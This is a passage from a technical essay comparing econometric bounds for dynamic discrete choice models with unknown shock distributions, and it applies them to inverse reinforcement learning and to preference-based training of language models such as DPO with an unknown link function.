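| Mixture, free care | 2.31 | 1.70 (1.46 to 1.94) | 1.72 (1.28 to 2.18) | 1.10 to 3.99 |
| Gumbel, current price | 1.53 | 1.43 (1.22 to 1.65) | 1.45 (1.24 to 1.66) | 1.01 to 1.82 |
| Gumbel, free care | 1.64 | 1.67 (1.43 to 1.91) | 1.74 (1.35 to 2.12) | 1.18 to 3.29 |

At the current price, all the intervals contain the true value. For free care with mixture shocks, the true value is about five standard errors above the logit estimate, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Logit predicts about 1.7 visits in both populations, although free care adds 0.82 visits in one and only 0.11 in the other.

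The flexible model barely improves the estimate, which is 1.72 instead of 1.70. Its intervals better reflect the researcher's uncertainty, but the credible interval still ends at 2.18, below the true value of 2.31. Only the interval for the identified set contains the true value, and it is six times as wide as the logit interval.

That interval also starts below the estimated number of visits at the current price. The shock distributions that imply few visits when care is free may also imply few visits now, so this does not mean that free care might reduce visits. A government that wants to know the effect of free care should compute the interval for the change in visits directly.

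Norets and Shimizu report one simulated sample for each kind of shock. Their results show that logit can mislead, but they don't show how often each interval would contain the true value in repeated samples.

#### How much the prior still matters

They also repeated the free-care prediction with two other priors. One allows more variation in the centres of the shocks and in the weight people give to consumption. The other resembles the prior from the bus exercise, with two clusters of likely centres and scales.

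| Prior | Mixture shocks: credible interval | Mixture shocks: identified set | Gumbel shocks: credible interval | Gumbel shocks: identified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.28 to 2.18 | 1.10 to 3.99 | 1.35 to 2.12 | 1.18 to 3.29 |
| More variation | 1.18 to 2.28 | 1.13 to 4.97 | 1.24 to 2.48 | 1.20 to 3.77 |
| Two clusters | 1.16 to 3.04 | 1.08 to 5.16 | 1.29 to 1.95 | 1.16 to 2.17 |

Norets and Shimizu conclude that moderate changes in the prior do not substantively affect their findings. This conclusion is fair for the main comparison, since the interval for the identified set contains the truth every time. But with mixture shocks, the prior determines whether the credible interval contains the true value of 2.31.

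The intervals for the identified set also change with the prior, although in theory they should not depend on its shape in large samples. With Gumbel shocks, the upper end is 3.77 under one prior and 2.17 under another. The sample is small, but the difference is probably also due partly to how Norets and Shimizu compute the ends. They take the most extreme values among the simulated draws, and the main run has only 20,000 steps. If the prior gives little probability to the shock distributions that produce an extreme value, the walk may never reach them, and the reported interval is then too narrow.

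A researcher can check for this by running the walk longer and under several priors. She could also search for the ends directly, as Christensen and Connault do.

### Confidence sets from the bus records

Even the two-action method needs an extra step with real data such as Rust's records. If operating costs rise with mileage, the model implies that the replacement probability rises too. But the observed frequencies go up and down by chance, and at many mileages nobody replaced an engine. No cost parameters would reproduce those frequencies exactly, so an identified set computed directly from them would be empty.

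Norets and Tang therefore estimate the choice probabilities under a prior that excludes any list the model cannot produce, using a linear program to check each candidate list. They find that an apparently neutral prior can be very informative. If each of the 90 replacement probabilities has a uniform prior and the probabilities must rise with mileage, the highest one is the largest of 90 uniform draws, which averages 0.99. Its true value in their simulation is 0.14. They instead use a more flexible prior in which the probabilities depend on one another, so that all of them can be low together.

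To get a 90% confidence set for the cost parameters, they keep the 90% of posterior draws whose choice and transition probabilities are closest to the centre of the posterior. They compute the identified set for each of these draws by linear programming and take the union of these sets. The union may be larger than necessary, but they prove that any confidence set for the identified set contains a union of this form.

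For Rust's fourth group of buses, the logit estimates and standard errors given earlier imply 90% intervals of 7.5 to 12.7 for the intercept and −0.0033 to −0.0012 for the slope. These intervals assume Gumbel shocks. Norets and Tang concluded from their confidence set that this assumption can greatly affect the estimates.

For predictions, sampling error can be a larger problem than partial identification. Norets and Tang simulated 5,000 buses, each from a new engine to its first replacement, and predicted replacement probabilities after the change in how fast mileage accumulates. At most mileages, the identified set was small compared with the spread of the posterior. The peak heights of the posterior densities suggest a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points at interval 5 and 2 percentage points at interval 80, which few engines reach. At high mileage, keeping the quantiles close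 to those of the logistic distribution (bd = 0.25) made the predictions much more precise, but the looser bd = 1 made no visible difference.

On their PC, 100 steps of the random walk took about 38 seconds, so a run of 3 million steps would take about 13 days. Norets and Shimizu's closed forms are therefore useful with two actions as well, because each step then requires solving the Bellman equation instead of a linear program.

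### Standard errors for the ends of an interval

A researcher who wants bounds on a single number might prefer to estimate the two ends of the identified set and attach a standard error to each. In July 2026, Scheid and colleagues gave conditions under which this works for static choices from new menus. Each end is the solution of a linear program, so the upper end, for example, is the smallest of many linear functions of the choice probabilities. If two of these functions tie for smallest, a slight change in the data can change which one is smallest, and the usual normal approximation fails. Their conditions exclude such ties, so the same function remains the smallest near the true choice probabilities. The estimated end is then approximately normal in large samples, and the researcher can estimate its variance.

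These methods leave the distribution of preferences open but assume a formula, such as logit, for the probability that each type of person chooses each option. In a static model, leaving the distribution open also relaxes the logit assumption for the population as a whole, because mixtures of logit models can approximate any random utility model (McFadden and Train, 2000). The mixture formula for Pr(a | x) has the same form, with shock components in place of types of people.

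The results do not carry over directly to a dynamic model with unknown shocks. Scheid and colleagues note that their framework can include sequential decisions like Zurcher's, but each type's choice probabilities must still be known, and computing them from the Bellman equation requires knowing the shock distribution F. In a dynamic model, F also affects the continuation values, so the choice probabilities are no longer linear in F.

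Their approach could still be useful for Norets and Tang's two-action model, where linear programs also give the ends of the interval for any single utility. In that model's constraints, the choice probabilities multiply the unknowns, so the ends are not linear functions of the choice probabilities even without ties. Standard errors would therefore need a separate proof, but they could give narrower intervals than the union over all plausible choice probabilities.

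## The same assumption in reward learning

Researchers who train AI systems face a problem much like Rust's. They try to infer a reward function from what people do, because it is hard to write down one that captures what people want from a robot or a chatbot. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward is what economists call a per-period utility, and a policy is a list of choice probabilities, one for each action in each state.

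An algorithm that infers rewards needs a behavioural model, which links a person's reward to their policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy as the three most common. Under optimality, a person never takes an inferior action, so a single mistake contradicts the model. The other two models allow for mistakes with an exponential formula. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where T is the temperature. When T is high, the choices are almost uniformly random, and when T is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action.

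If the goal is only to imitate someone, an inaccurate reward may do no harm. But Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what the person really wants, which is also the economist's aim.

### Entropy in place of shocks

Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-causal-entropy reward learning in 2010. The entropy of a choice, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how unpredictable it is. Many policies may match certain averages of the observed behaviour, such as how often a driver uses motorways, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this idea to Jaynes, who argued for the option that assumes the least structure beyond the data.

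The resulting policy is also the best one for a person who values both reward and entropy. In a state where the actions have lifetime values v(a), this person picks probabilities π(a) to maximize

Σ π(a)v(a) − T Σ π(a) log π(a)

The solution is π(a) proportional to exp[v(a)/T], and the maximum is T log Σ exp[v(a)/T]. With T = 1, these are the logit choice probability and the log-sum formula. The maximum enters the continuation value, so the Bellman equation is the same as in the dynamic logit model.

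*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the equivalence as a theorem. Given the same rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, a model with an entropy weight of one and a model with mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale imply the same policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. The equivalence requires causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in a person's choices. An earlier method used the entropy of whole trajectories. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that this differs from causal entropy when transitions are random.

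Deriving the formula from entropy still requires an assumption about the shock distribution F. Entropy equals the average shock from the chosen action under the logit assumption. Other shock distributions give a different average, so a researcher who believed the shocks were normal would have to replace entropy with a different function of the choice probabilities. Jaynes's argument is about how cautious a researcher should be, and it provides no evidence about how people choose.

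### A Boltzmann rule without foresight

Skalse and Abate define Boltzmann rationality differently. They apply the exponential formula to optimal action values, which satisfy

M(a, x) = u(a, x) + β Σ G(x′ | x, a) max over j of M(j, x′)

This equation uses a maximum where the logit model uses a log-sum. The person chooses randomly today but values each action as if all later choices will be optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses such a rule, treats random choice as an error in optimization.

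The two models are identical when β = 0, and some researchers call both Boltzmann-rational. With a positive discount factor, they can imply quite different rewards. For the firm that leaves its market 10% of the time, with β = 0.95 and T = 1, both models imply that staying is worth log 9, or 2.197, more than leaving. In the logit model, much of that advantage comes from the chance to leave later, and the inferred payoff is 0.010 per period. In the model without foresight, the firm expects to stay forever, so its payoff must be 0.05 × 2.197 = 0.110. The difference of 0.100 is four times the effect of replacing logistic shocks with normal ones.

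The two models also predict different responses to a tax cut. If the cut is worth 0.2 per period, the exit rate falls to 1.2% in the logit model but to 0.2% in the model without foresight. A researcher who describes the model only as "Boltzmann" has not given others enough information to reproduce either prediction.

### Payoffs or mistakes

In Rust's model, a shock is a real part of the payoff, whereas the randomness in reward learning often represents mistakes, such as a pilot pressing the wrong button.

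For a single decision, the two interpretations can imply the same behaviour but different welfare. Suppose one action is worth 2.197 and the other 0, so the person chooses the better action 90% of the time. If the shocks are real payoffs, the expected value is log(1 + 9) = 2.303. If they are mistakes, it is 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.978. The difference of 0.325 is the entropy of the choice.

An assistant that always picked the better action for this person would lower welfare by 0.105 in the first case and raise it by 0.220 in the second.

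The gap can be much larger when choices repeat. In the logit model, the firm's expected value before each decision is 2.30, of which 2.24 is discounted entropy and 0.06 comes from the payoff of 0.010. If the firm's exits were instead mistakes made at the same rate, its value would be 0.06.

The distinction matters for policy because it determines whether a ban on leaving helps or hurts the firm. In the logit model, the ban lowers the firm's value from 2.30 to 0.20, because the firm can no longer leave when leaving is attractive. In the model without foresight, where the payoff is 0.110 and exits are mistakes, the ban raises the firm's value from 0.68 to 2.20.

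Data on how the firm responds to a tax cut could help show whether it anticipates the randomness in its later choices. But if the firm does anticipate it, choices alone cannot show whether the randomness reflects real payoffs or mistakes. That requires other evidence, such as whether people reverse their decisions when they have time to reconsider.

### Which wrong models still give the right policy

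Skalse and Abate ask what happens when an algorithm with unlimited data uses the wrong behavioural model. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward and, more strictly, by whether it ranks all policies in the same order. Both standards evaluate policies by reward alone, without shocks or entropy.

| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right despite an error |
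|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is correct and the person takes every optimal action | Never; even a correct model does not guarantee it |
| Boltzmann on optimal values | If every action has positive probability and the optimal actions are the most likely | Only if the error is in the temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if the error is in the entropy weight |

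The temperature may differ from one reward function to another, but it must be the same in every state. A person who makes more mistakes in difficult states can therefore satisfy the condition for optimal policies but not the condition for the ranking.

The shape of F matters in a similar way. Suppose a myopic person chooses action 1 in state A 80% of the time and in state B 98% of the time. Logistic and normal errors both imply that action 1 is better in both states, but the utility difference in B is 2.81 times the difference in A with logistic errors and 2.44 times with normal errors. If A occurs 2.6 times as often as B, getting B wrong is therefore worse than getting A wrong with logistic errors, but less bad with normal errors.

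Someone who maximizes causal entropy may favour an action with a lower total reward because it keeps more options open. For example, suppose one action pays 0.5 and ends the problem, while another pays nothing but leads to a choice between two options that also pay nothing. With β = 0.95 and an entropy weight of one, the second action is worth 0.95 × log 2 = 0.66, so the person chooses it more often than the first.

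The exit example shows how a wrong F can lead to a wrong optimal policy. If the shocks are Laplace, the firm's payoff is negative, and a firm that counts only rewards should leave. Under the logit model the payoff is positive, which implies that the firm should stay.

#### Errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The proof for the discount factor uses potential shaping, which adds βΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to x′, where Φ is any function of the state. Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but only when future rewards are discounted by the same β. An algorithm that assumes a slightly wrong β may return a reward with a very large Φ, so a small error in β can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

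For the exiting firm, suppose the true discount factor β is 0.95 and the algorithm assumes 0.951. A payoff of 4.91 for staying and 100 for leaving would fit the 10% exit rate exactly. But at the true β, these payoffs make staying forever worth 98.1, so leaving appears better by almost 2 units. Payoffs inferred with the correct β make staying better by 0.20.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures distances between rewards and finds that, for a wide class of models, even very small errors in the discount factor β or the transition probabilities can lead to an inferred reward far from the true one.

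Economists normalize the payoff of one action, which removes this problem in the exit example. If we know that leaving has a payoff of 0, raising β from 0.95 to 0.951 changes the inferred payoff by only 0.0023. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when researchers restrict the possible rewards. But the normalization helps only if it is true, and a robot's demonstrator may have no action with a known reward.

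### How much a wrong human model distorts rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, assume that the reward depends on parameters θ with a unique true value. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one.

Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a hypothetical person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. This person overvalues tiny regions around the actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

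Their positive result requires the log-likelihood to be strongly concave in θ, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies

The algorithm picks the parameters that make the assumed model fit the data best. In large samples, the true parameters fit worse than these by at most the divergence. If the divergence is small and the likelihood curves sharply, the estimated parameters must therefore be close to the true ones.

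The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound also becomes useless as c approaches zero, which happens when very different rewards fit almost equally well. Concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is optimal for low and high values of θ but not for values in between.

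They extend the bound to people who misjudge how the environment works or discount the future too heavily. The extended bounds are very loose at realistic discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. The unknown reward in their grid experiments lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9.

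The experiments are therefore more informative. In three 8-by-4 gridworlds, an agent can walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimate this risk or are too impatient, then inferred the goal's value with a model that ignores the bias. The error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the simulated people's policy and the model's.

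Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm has to infer the pad's position. Each simulated dataset contained 10,000 observations. They also collected trajectories from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues gradually mixed this human policy into the assumed near-optimal one, the inferred position became more accurate.

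The human experiment is encouraging, but it is an easy test because the mixture moves directly towards the correct model and eventually reaches it. A researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no guarantee of doing either. The experiments also infer only one number at a time.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports much larger losses from assuming Boltzmann rationality when simulated people have other biases, both in random decision problems and in a driving task. Knowing the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often helps considerably even if the assumed strength is wrong. The two papers suggest that improving the human model is worthwhile but the standard model can be a poor starting point.

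Learning the human model and the reward together is harder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that a preference for simple explanations always allows degenerate solutions. One such solution describes any person as perfectly rational and wanting exactly what they did. Economists face the same difficulty when they leave both payoffs and F unrestricted.

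### Pairwise preferences with an unknown link

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives

Pr(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r₁ − r₀)])

where r₁ and r₀ are the rewards of the two responses. This is the two-action logit formula with β = 0, so it follows from adding an independent Gumbel shock to each reward. The function that converts a reward difference into a probability, called the link, is the distribution F from the earlier sections.

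Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves the link unknown. His goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy satisfies

π(y | prompt) ∝ π_ref(y | prompt) exp[r(y)/T]

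The logarithm of π/π_ref is therefore the reward divided by T, plus a constant for each prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses this relationship to fit a policy directly to the comparisons with a logistic link. Kallus keeps the relationship but lets the link be any distribution function. The constant cancels in comparisons. The unknown link absorbs T, but he can still recover the policy because the permitted distance from the reference model determines how strongly the policy should respond to rewards.

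#### Why three responses help

If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the two reward differences must be equal whatever F is, so the difference between A and C is twice as large. The frequency with which people prefer A to C therefore gives another point on F. It would be 84.5% with logistic shocks, 85.3% with normal shocks and 82.0% with Laplace shocks. Distinguishing logistic from normal shocks would take roughly 8,000 comparisons of A and C, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly.

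With a sufficiently rich set of responses, this additivity identifies reward differences up to scale. Kallus also assumes that

- the class of policies he searches contains the best policy;
- the link is the same for every prompt and pair of responses;
- the comparisons cover the responses that the reference model produces.

A common link would fail if people agreed about answers to arithmetic questions but were divided about political ones. Kallus considers a weaker assumption, which requires only that the median of the shocks always be zero. As in Manski's maximum score method, one can then learn from the data which response is better, but generally not by how much. That is enough to choose the best response to a prompt, but not to decide how far to depart from the reference model.

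#### What the new methods achieve

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the policy. The first fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy. The second estimates the link by regressing people's choices on the reward differences that the policy implies. The third scores a policy by how correctly it ranks pairs of comparisons, so it doesn't need to estimate a link.

Ranking can require far more data than the regression method. For one complex class of policies, Kallus's bounds imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as many comparisons with regression and about 4,000 times as many with ranking.

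He tested the methods with links ranging from logistic to almost flat in the middle. With the flattest link, raising the reward difference from −1 to 1 increases the preference probability only from 44% to 56%. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 comparisons each, every method did well when the link was logistic. As the link became flatter, DPO did worse, while the regression method performed best throughout.

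Kallus then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated comparisons for 5,000 prompts. DPO again lost accuracy as the link moved away from logistic, and the ranking method was the most stable of the alternatives. He ran this experiment only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because another model supplied the rewards, the results show that the methods can handle an unusual link but don't show that human preferences have one.

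### Rewards from the logarithm of a policy

In his work on sequential choices, however, Kallus keeps the logit assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) combines methods from both fields. It lets rewards and transition probabilities take flexible forms and assumes that the discount factor is known and that every action has a positive probability in every state.

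Their main result is that the logarithm of the observed choice probability, log π(a | x), can serve as a reward. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same.

For the exiting firm, the substitute rewards are log 0.9 = −0.105 for staying and log 0.1 = −2.303 for leaving. Staying forever is worth −0.105/0.05 = −2.107, which is 0.195 more than leaving at once. This matches the earlier calculation but doesn't require knowing the payoff from leaving.

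The method depends on the shape of F. With normal shocks, staying forever would be better than leaving by 0.69, but with Laplace shocks it would be worse by 0.37. The method therefore still requires a known shock distribution, even though it no longer requires a known payoff.

To recover the rewards themselves, van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Setting one action's payoff to zero is a special case of this. They also provide confidence intervals that remain valid when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy and transition probabilities.

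Their policy values include rewards but not shocks. If the shocks are real payoffs, comparing a person's current behaviour with a fixed rule understates the benefit of being able to respond to the shocks. The comparison omits the discounted entropy, which accounted for 2.24 of the firm's 2.30 units.

### Which econometric bounds carry over

Christensen and Connault's method carries over most easily. It can be applied to the Bradley–Terry model and to maximum-causal-entropy models whose random term represents shocks. Norets and Tang's linear programs apply unchanged to a two-action problem if the shocks are real payoffs that the person anticipates and their distribution is the same in every state. Robots and game players usually have more than two actions, which brings back the computational difficulties described earlier.

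For pairwise preferences, only the quantiles of F matter, because β = 0. The inequalities in Lemma 4 still apply. Reward differences must also add up, which gives further linear equations, so the bounds can be tighter than for unrelated yes-or-no choices.

If the random term represents mistakes the person does not anticipate, Lemma 1 no longer holds, because the continuation value includes no gain from later shocks. We then have to derive new bounds, but they may be narrower. For the exiting firm, suppose the median of F is zero and the scale follows the log 2 convention. The payoff lies between −0.66 and 0.35 if the shocks are real, and between 0 and 0.35 if they are unanticipated mistakes. In the second case, the payoff must be positive because the firm stays more often than it leaves.

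Other premises are harder to meet with reward-learning data. Computing the identified sets requires the choice probability in every state, which Rust could estimate by grouping buses into 90 mileage intervals. A player of Lunar Lander may never reach exactly the same position and speed twice, so Hong and colleagues had to train a model to estimate the human policy. An error in that model would also affect the bounds.

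The assumption that shocks have the same distribution F in every state is also doubtful when people make more mistakes in difficult situations. If F can vary across states without limit and the shocks are real payoffs, every reward function is compatible with every policy. If the shocks are mistakes with a median of zero in every state and there are two actions, researchers can still infer the optimal policy, but not the size of the rewards.

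The bounds also assume that the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities. This is plausible for a maintenance superintendent who has watched mileage accumulate for years, but it was false for the Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity. Allowing for other shock distributions would not correct for their misjudgment.
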